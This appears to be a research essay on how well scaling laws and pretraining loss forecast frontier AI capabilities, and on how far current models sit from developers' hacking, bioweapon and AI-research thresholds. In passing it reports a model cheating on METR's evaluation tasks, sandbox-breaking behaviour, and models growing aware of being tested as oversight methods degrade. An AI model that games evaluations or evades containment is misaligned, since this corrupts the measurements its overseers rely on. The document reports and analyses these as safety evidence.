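Averages over many tests are much easier to predict than single tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of text, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Using about 300 times less compute than their targets, they predicted the loss to within 0.7 percent. For the second step they used the curve

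error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where the error rate is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, averaged over 17 tests, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. With 20 times less compute than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, they predicted this average to within 0.05 to 2.9 percent of its value, depending on the training data.

Their forecasts for four single tests were off by between 2 and 82 percent, again measured as a share of the error rate. If a model gets 30 percent of the questions wrong, a forecast that is 82 percent off misses by about 25 percentage points. Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high on some tests cancel forecasts that are too low on others. If the errors on 17 tests were independent and about equally large, the average would have about a quarter of the typical error. Averaging doesn't help predict whether a model will cross a danger threshold for a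 single ability such as hacking. If the model is worse than forecast at trivia and better than forecast at hacking, the forecast average may be exactly right and the model may still be over the threshold.

The 0.05 percent error also depended heavily on one of the small models. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest one from the second step, the error for the same target rose to 10.6 percent. That model had used about nine tenths of the compute spent on the small models, so removing it widened the compute gap between them and the target from about 20-fold to more than 200-fold. Unlike the forecast of the scores, a forecast of the loss remained accurate across a gap of this size.

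The 17 tests were chosen from a set of 46 because at least one small model had scored 10 points above chance on each. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, rose before falling again, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

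Some of this is unsurprising, since a test on which small models can only guess will show no trend until some model is good enough to beat chance. A competent forecaster would decline to predict many of these tests, so the 61 percent figure isn't a fair estimate of how often such a forecaster would fail. But a developer can't decline so easily when the test measures a danger, even if none of its small models scores above chance.

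Lourie and colleagues also compared two research teams' results on the same tests and found that changing how the models were built or how the test was formatted could change the shape of the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but improved steadily in the other's. The teams had used different model designs and given the models different numbers of answers to choose from. Lourie and colleagues stress that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better methods may make these forecasts more reliable.

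### Why a smooth loss gives a ragged score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes much of the difficulty of predicting test scores to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 10 percent to the right answer and 5 percent to the most likely wrong answer, while a larger model assigns 20 percent to the right answer and 25 percent to the wrong one. A scaling law might have predicted that the probability of the right answer would double, but the larger model now gets the question wrong.

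The study followed individual questions through each stage of scoring in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available answers, and it fell further when they marked each answer simply as right or wrong.

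This suggests predicting the wrong answers as well, and Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of this by replacing the loss on the correct answer with a loss that takes every option into account. The second step became more accurate on average, but the combined forecast got worse, with an average error of more than 5 points. The new loss varied so little between models that tiny errors in the first step became large ones in the second. On PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83 percent.

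### Predicting the score directly

A forecaster can avoid compounding two errors by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula has only two constants to fit for each test. They fitted it to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of these. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 points, the largest of all, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

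In a separate comparison on the paper's own data, the direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better, even though they predicted the large ones worse. A close fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will be good, but it is the only evidence a developer has before the run.

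By contrast, Bhagia and colleagues had earlier forecast scores directly from model size and data, and missed by more than 30 points on average. But they fitted seven constants to the final results of 16 models and extrapolated a long way, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and extrapolated a short way. So the direct method seems to work well when the curve is simple and the extrapolation is short.

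Staying that close to the target is expensive, because a 6.7-fold gap means training a model with 15 percent of the target's compute. A frontier developer may already have such a model from its previous generation, but it has probably changed its training recipe since. Krajewski and colleagues warn that their curves hold only for a given mixture of training data. When they trained models on general web text alone, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

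They also left out small models that scored within 5 points of chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from test to test. They report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, so a developer couldn't use their results to calculate the probability that a model's score will exceed a given threshold.

The table gives the main results. The gap is the target model's compute divided by the combined compute of the small models, except for OpenAI and for Krajewski and colleagues, where it is divided by the compute of the largest small model alone.

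| Forecast by | What they predicted | Gap in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on internal code | at least 10,000 | "high accuracy", no figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, without the 15 hardest problems | at least 1,000 | small, except on the easiest group |
| Gadre and colleagues | loss | about 300 | 0.7% of the loss |
| Gadre and colleagues | average error rate on 17 tests | about 20 | 0.05–2.9% of the error rate |
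| Gadre and colleagues | error rates on four single tests | about 20 | 2–82% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | scores on eight tests, smaller target | 31 | 3.8 points on average, 10.4 at worst |
| Bhagia and colleagues | scores on eight tests, larger target | 75 | 4.2 points on average, 11.1 at worst |
| Krajewski and colleagues | scores on 12 tests | up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on the worst test |

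### Using other developers' models

Training a ladder of small models costs money, and it covers only one recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 public models from 21 families instead. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97 percent of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. The first was a kind of general ability, and accounted for nearly 80 percent by itself. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. They then predicted harder tests from these numbers with an S-shaped curve,

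ln(q/(1 − q)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where q is the score on the harder test, S₁ to S₃ are the three numbers, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

In their main tests, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and checked them against 30 stronger ones. Earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability on some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words. With so many models to compare, the jumps appeared as steep but smooth curves, and the forecasters could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict where the rise would occur. Their predictions from weaker models also came close to GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take many actions in a row.

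Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. This is better evidence than a fit to existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to match the newer models' scores.

However, the three numbers come from the new model's own scores on the easier benchmarks, so a developer using the method before training would first have to predict the numbers from compute, which brings back the two-step problem. The method is more useful at a checkpoint, where a developer could use cheap tests to estimate the result of an expensive one. Even then, the agent results rest on only one or two held-out models for each collection.

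### Reinforcement learning and dangerous capabilities

The forecasts from small models trained with the same recipe all concern pretraining. Gadre and colleagues leave the effects of later training to future work, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that it can change the scores. Ruan and colleagues predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning, and from sampling several answers and taking the most common, but both methods use a finished model without training it further.

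Reinforcement learning may behave differently from pretraining, where every token gives the model something to learn from. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, while a slightly better model that occasionally succeeds can start to improve. A small model's score could therefore stay flat on a task that a large model eventually masters. For this reason, the pretraining errors can't show how precisely OpenAI could forecast from the smaller runs it studied in August 2026, while its largest run was on hold.

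The tests and models in these studies also differ greatly from those relevant to the decisions in the optimist argument. Among the same-recipe studies, the largest model with prediction errors reported in points has 32 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues predicted its scores with the same ladder, using 0.45 percent of the model's training compute. The errors were larger overall than for the two smaller models, although they stayed within 3 points on three of the steadier tests, which cover everyday scenes, household physics and social situations. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI predicted its results, but the task was writing short Python functions. None of these forecasts was about whether a frontier model could break into a defended network or help someone make a biological weapon.

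## Does a predictable loss show which abilities will appear?

Researchers can use a predicted loss to predict a test score only if the test already exists. A developer could therefore predict its next model's loss to the second decimal place and still learn nothing about an ability that nobody has written a test for. Jakub Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, suggests that the company is in roughly this position.

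### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki thinks of pretraining as building a compressor. A good predictor of text can also compress it, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so unsurprising text takes up little space. In his simplified account, pretraining gives a model latent abilities, which prompting, finetuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning then draw out. The loss measures progress in pretraining, and it has stayed useful for longer than most of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. By around GPT-4, models scored so close to the maximum on those benchmarks that the scores no longer separated good models from better ones.

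His figures come from held-out code in OpenAI's codebase. The table adds the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
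| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

OpenAI has been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started when it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He adds that OpenAI may not be testing today for the abilities that will appear next.

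He says only that he extrapolated from recent progress to get 0.68 to 0.70. The window begins 0.06 past the model that solved the mathematics problems, and GPT-4 was 0.08 past GPT-3.5, so he may expect something notable after another step of about the usual size. That would be a reasonable guess about when the next surprise will come, but it wouldn't help a developer choose safeguards.

### Why a small change in loss can bring a new ability

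Bhagia and colleagues used loss to predict several test scores to within a few points, but these were existing tests on which small models could already do better than chance. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's graph would be too strong if applied to every ability. It seems right for abilities such as resolving open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki concedes nearly as much.

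Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over every token. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on noticing a security flaw, and that a new model gives the right token a probability of 50 percent in these places, where its predecessor gave 1 percent. The loss falls by

ln(0.50/0.01) / 1,000 = 0.004

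A developer that forecasts the loss to two decimal places couldn't tell apart two models whose losses differ by 0.004. The loss could also fall by that much because the new model is slightly better at predicting how programmers word their comments.

Long tasks magnify small improvements as well. If a task has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. At 99.5 percent per step, it succeeds in 8 percent. That improvement would turn a poor tool into a useful one for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

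The weak point in the optimist argument is the common-scale premise. The developer can forecast the loss, but it doesn't know at what loss a model becomes dangerous. As an invented example, suppose it believes that the threshold for hacking is at a loss of about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and it forecasts 0.74 for its next model. Even if that forecast is perfect, the model has a 9 percent chance of crossing the threshold. To reduce this to 1 percent, the developer would have to stop at a loss of 0.77, and OpenAI already has a model with a lower loss than that. The real uncertainty about the threshold is probably larger than 0.03, since the field did not foresee the abilities that appeared at 0.76.

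Distances on the loss scale are also hard to interpret. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better without showing how much better. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or a large gain in score a small one. The loss has the same problem, which may get worse as models improve. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, or irreducible loss, and nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's code.

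The compute needed to lower the loss by a given amount depends heavily on where the floor is. If halving the distance to the floor takes 100 times as much compute, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 23 times as much with a floor of 0.60, and about 190 times as much with a floor of 0.65. A developer therefore can't assume that a margin of 0.06 represents as much progress as the last drop of 0.06 did.

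### Models with similar loss and different abilities

OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki's caveat about chain-of-thought reasoning allows for progress that doesn't come from pretraining.

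The pair also weakens the inference from loss to ability in the mathematics case. The model at 0.76 presumably had OpenAI's latest reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, and either could have made the difference. Mowshowitz similarly asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about these models improves over time. OpenAI could investigate this by giving the same later training to several base models (models that have only been pretrained) with different losses and comparing what they can do, but Pachocki's essay reports no such experiment.

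Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained its latest base model on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days in August and September, and that later training was still under way in mid-October. By then Microsoft could have measured the loss exactly, but many of the finished model's abilities did not yet exist.

### Is the graph itself reliable?

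OpenAI's models have not all used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer and longer tokens, and each longer token is harder to predict. The loss per token can then rise even though the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the tokens corrects for this:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

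A loss of 0.80 nats per token with 4-byte tokens and a loss of 0.88 nats per token with 4.4-byte tokens both equal 0.29 bits per byte.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, and if the newer tokens are longer on this code, the later models are better than they look and the tokenizer change accounts for part of the plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The change came too early to explain the steep improvement in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation.

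The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. However, every model is tested on the same text, which is a fixed snapshot of company code according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An unlucky sample would probably shift all the scores in the same direction, so an artefact would more likely come from something that changed between models. For example, if OpenAI trained its later models on more of its other code, they might have learned the company's coding habits and become better at predicting the held-out code without becoming much more capable in general.

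The choice of text matters even if the graph is sound. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A developer whose training data contains less code could likewise have a model that predicts code worse than OpenAI's but is equally dangerous.

Microsoft avoided most of these problems when it published its result. Its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, which Suleyman said was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are comparable. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case and said comparing other laboratories might require bits per byte and different evaluation data. That data would have to be kept secret from the people training the models, or a developer could lower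 its score by training on it.

### Limiting the loss itself

Limiting the loss, as Pachocki proposes, avoids much of this because developers forecast loss better than any other quantity and would need to forecast nothing else. Suppose the loss must not fall below 0.70 and forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.005, close to the 0.7 percent error that Gadre and colleagues found. A developer that tolerates a 1 percent chance of crossing the limit needs a margin of 2.33 × 0.005, or about 0.012, so it could start a run with a forecast loss as low as 0.712. It could also measure the loss at every checkpoint and stop early if the loss gets too close to 0.70.

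Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting compute, the more obvious choice. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for slowing development but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Microsoft may be an example of this efficiency. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told employees in October that their base model was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's and had needed a quarter of the compute. If he is right, a compute limit would have treated two similar models very differently.

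AI may soon speed up the discovery of more efficient training methods. Pachocki thinks it could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doesn't expect work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. His colleague Boaz Barak described a feedback loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas. A limit on the loss would still apply whichever methods a developer used to reach it.

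Developers can choose a limit on loss without knowing what lies past it, but they need to know that the models it allows are tolerable. If the best model so far has a loss of 0.76 and the limit is 0.70, the agreement permits every model in between on the assumption that none will have unmanageable abilities. Pachocki's window is weak evidence for that assumption, because he named it without knowing what to expect, and nobody foresaw the abilities that have already appeared.

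Cautious developers could set the limit just past the best model they have thoroughly tested, then move it a little at a time. Pachocki envisages successive limits. But the security example shows that a useful new ability could appear within 0.004, and steps that small would require developers to stop for new tests after every slight improvement. Larger steps would be more practical, but developers would have to guess how much can change within each one.

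Pachocki's proposal ties the limit to better oversight, so it depends less on guesses about which abilities will appear. His example of a milestone that developers would have to reach first is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. This kind of condition is sensible because nobody knows what the next abilities will be. A monitor that reveals what a model is planning helps whether the model is good at hacking or at something nobody has thought to test.

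But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Oversight may also get harder before developers reach the limit. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as the loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

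### What later training could add within the limit

If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, then on OpenAI's figures they could still have built something close to GPT-5.2 with little or no breach of the agreement. The loss would hardly have changed during the whole shift to reasoning models.

Pachocki could answer that pretraining had already put those abilities into GPT-4. He writes that GPT-4's skill with chain-of-thought reasoning motivated OpenAI to draw it out with further training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, from 2025, mentions a paper that supports this view. The paper suggests that reasoning training adds no new capabilities and helps models apply what they already know more efficiently. If that is right, the loss does cap what later training can achieve, and developers should set the limit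 according to the most that any later training could draw out. In 2023, however, developers did not yet have the methods to draw it out, so they couldn't have measured the cap.

The proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so an industry standard could also limit the finished model's abilities. A developer would then have to forecast those abilities, including the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. A limit on the loss alone would make this problem worse, because developers close to the limit would have a reason to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where further gains wouldn't count toward it.

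### Would other developers adopt the measure?

Microsoft has gone furthest, committing to share its pretraining progress on a common held-out set. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI in publishing their scores. PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. This is a fair warning against treating perplexity as a measure of quality, but an unreliable model can still be dangerous, especially if an attacker can check its answers by trying them. Meta's Alexandr Wang called for urgent progress on safety at about the same time, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, but he was warning about AI systems that improve themselves and didn't discuss OpenAI's measure.

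Anthropic's position is less clear. Mowshowitz called on the company to publish its scores or explain why it thinks the measure is poor. He acknowledged that it had just listed its shares and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December, during which a new disclosure of this kind could create legal risks. He says Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly but hasn't named a concrete alternative.

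Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation on 30 November, including a waiting period for new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the proposals would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before release. Developers could adopt that rule without agreeing on a common measure of loss, but each would still have to forecast what its own model will be able to do.

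## How do the error bars compare with the distance to the thresholds?

To forecast how far its next model will be from a danger threshold, a developer has to start from its current model. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported reaching at least one of their own thresholds. When a model was still below a threshold, they could seldom say by how much.

| Danger | Threshold | Latest finding by the developer |
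|---|---|---|
| Hacking | OpenAI's Critical level | GPT-6 Astra reached it (September 2026) |
| Hacking | Anthropic's Tier 2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 is below it (November 2026) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic's CB-1, for known weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached it (September 2026) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic's CB-2, for new weapons | Claude Mythos 5.2 is below it (November 2026) |
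| Automated AI research | Anthropic's test of a doubled pace of progress | No sustained doubling (September 2026); Anthropic expects one and counts the threshold as met (November 2026) |

### Hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the Critical level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. Forecasts can no longer help OpenAI stay below that threshold, so it now has to justify further training on the basis of its safeguards against hacking.

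Anthropic's distance from its threshold is harder to judge. The company released its newest model in two versions on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and is open only to approved organisations. Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold requires a model that can carry out entire cyber operations alone, inventing new methods of attack and adapting to keep its access. The company says Mythos 5.2 can't do this. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold will be next time.

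We can't answer him with the test scores, partly because some of the tests have become too easy. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one in which models try to rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, against 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2's odds of finding a given flaw were nearly twice as high (8.6:1 against 4.3:1), though its score was only 8.3 percentage points higher. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also saw Mythos 5.2 roughly double the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 in practice.

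Scores on ExploitBench, another of Anthropic's hacking tests, are so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 problems, but some of the rest have no solution, so it is unclear how much higher a better model could score.

Comparing the two companies is also hard. OpenAI's model, Astra, crossed OpenAI's threshold in September, and two months later Anthropic's newest model was still below Anthropic's threshold. Astra may be better at hacking, or Anthropic's threshold may be higher, but the definitions are too loose for an outsider to tell which.

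### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes the company's two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) drew the same conclusion about that model, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

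Mythos 5.2 is closer to the thresholds, by an unknown amount. Anthropic had people use it on demanding research tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no submission so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

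Anthropic hasn't said how many days of work would amount to replacing a rare expert, so readers can't turn the graders' estimate into a margin. If the threshold were 30 days, Mythos 5.2 would be one doubling short of it, and if it were 120 days, three doublings short. The estimate rose by nearly 80 percent in the seven weeks between the two releases. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but if that pace continued, the margin would be about two months for the 30-day threshold and six months for the 120-day one.

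Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he doubts that this kind of trial will show when a model is about to overcome its remaining failures. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the company's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. A new definition can change a model's distance from a threshold even when the model stays the same, so a developer can't safely compare this year's distance with last year's.

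### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the only one in the table with a number. A model meets it if it can replace the company's research staff, or if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

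Six weeks later METR published a review that seems to contradict this. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

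METR's figure covers the whole change of pace, whatever caused it, whereas Anthropic's threshold counts only the part caused by AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80 percent and called that number very uncertain. If progress is now g times as fast as it was, and AI caused a share f of the increase, the acceleration attributable to AI is

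1 + f(g − 1)

With g = 2 and f = 0.8, this comes to 1.8, just below the threshold. With g = 3, it comes to 2.6. Overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI's contribution alone to double the pace, and METR's range extends well above and below that figure. The threshold also requires the doubling to be sustained, and it applies to research progress in general, not only tasks that are easy to specify.

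Anthropic as a whole could speed up by less than its individual employees do, for example if its experiments have to wait for computing time. Employees who used its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered these reports very weak evidence. Anthropic also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old.

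Four days after METR's review, the system card for Mythos 5.2 put the acceleration at 1.88, with a 95 percent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate is 0.12 below the threshold of 2, and its standard deviation is about 0.17. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits were at or above the threshold. To keep the chance of being over the threshold to 1 percent with the same margin, the standard deviation would have to be 0.05.

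Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling and should have treated the threshold as met. Anthropic has a partial defence, since the 1.88 figure includes acceleration that AI didn't cause. If AI caused exactly 80 percent of the acceleration, the overall figure has to exceed 2.25 to meet the threshold, and the chance of that is only about 2 percent on a bell curve. If AI caused all of it, the chance of meeting the threshold is about a quarter on the same curve, or a third according to the refits. Most of the disagreement is therefore about AI's share, which METR could estimate only roughly.

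Anthropic made the dispute largely moot the day after it released Mythos 5.2, when it declared in an updated filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. For the policy to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and it based its decision on what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that, on her reading of the review and the policy, Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

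The estimate rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.88 seven weeks later. At that rate, it would cover the remaining 0.12 in about two weeks and the full width of the interval in almost three months. Part of the rise may have come from adding newer models to the data, so these times are crude and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the interval was still several times wider than the distance to the threshold.

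Outsiders can't easily check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

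METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

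Direct tests of research ability are also running out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### How wide are the error bars in months?

None of the thresholds in the table refers to METR's time horizon. But METR publishes its time horizons with error bars, so they show how precisely an experienced evaluator can measure a frontier model at all. METR gives the model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve of the form

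chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

To locate h, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the collection had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The essay gives the 95 percent interval for the model's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

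If time horizons double every four months, the width of such an interval in months of progress is

4 × log₂(upper end / lower end)

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, was 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 5 to 40 hours, which spans three doublings, or 12 months of progress. But the model had cheated on some tasks. METR's strict method of scoring the cheating gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while its lenient method gave more than 270 hours. The gap between these two results is about 18 months of progress, which is wider than the interval itself.

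It isn't obvious which rule a developer should use. A model that gets around a test hasn't shown that it can do the task, so the lenient figure probably overstates its programming skill. But if the threshold is for hacking, finding an unintended way to get a result is close to the ability being measured.

| Measurement | Range in hours | Doublings | Months of progress, doubling every 4 months | Months of progress, doubling every 7 months |
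|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3–66 | 3.6 | 15 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5–55 | 2.7 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5–40 | 3.0 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict and lenient scoring of cheating | 11.3–270 or more | 4.6 or more | 18 or more | 32 or more |

The last column uses METR's older estimate of the doubling time, four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, points out that METR's newer data implies growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so four months is a reasonable choice. The decision hardly depends on it, because a developer that states its margin in time horizons has to convert the margin and the error at the same rate, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

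The doubling time matters more when the developer wants to know how long a margin will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. If the pace doubles, a developer that believes it has six months before the next threshold has only three.

### An uncertain starting point

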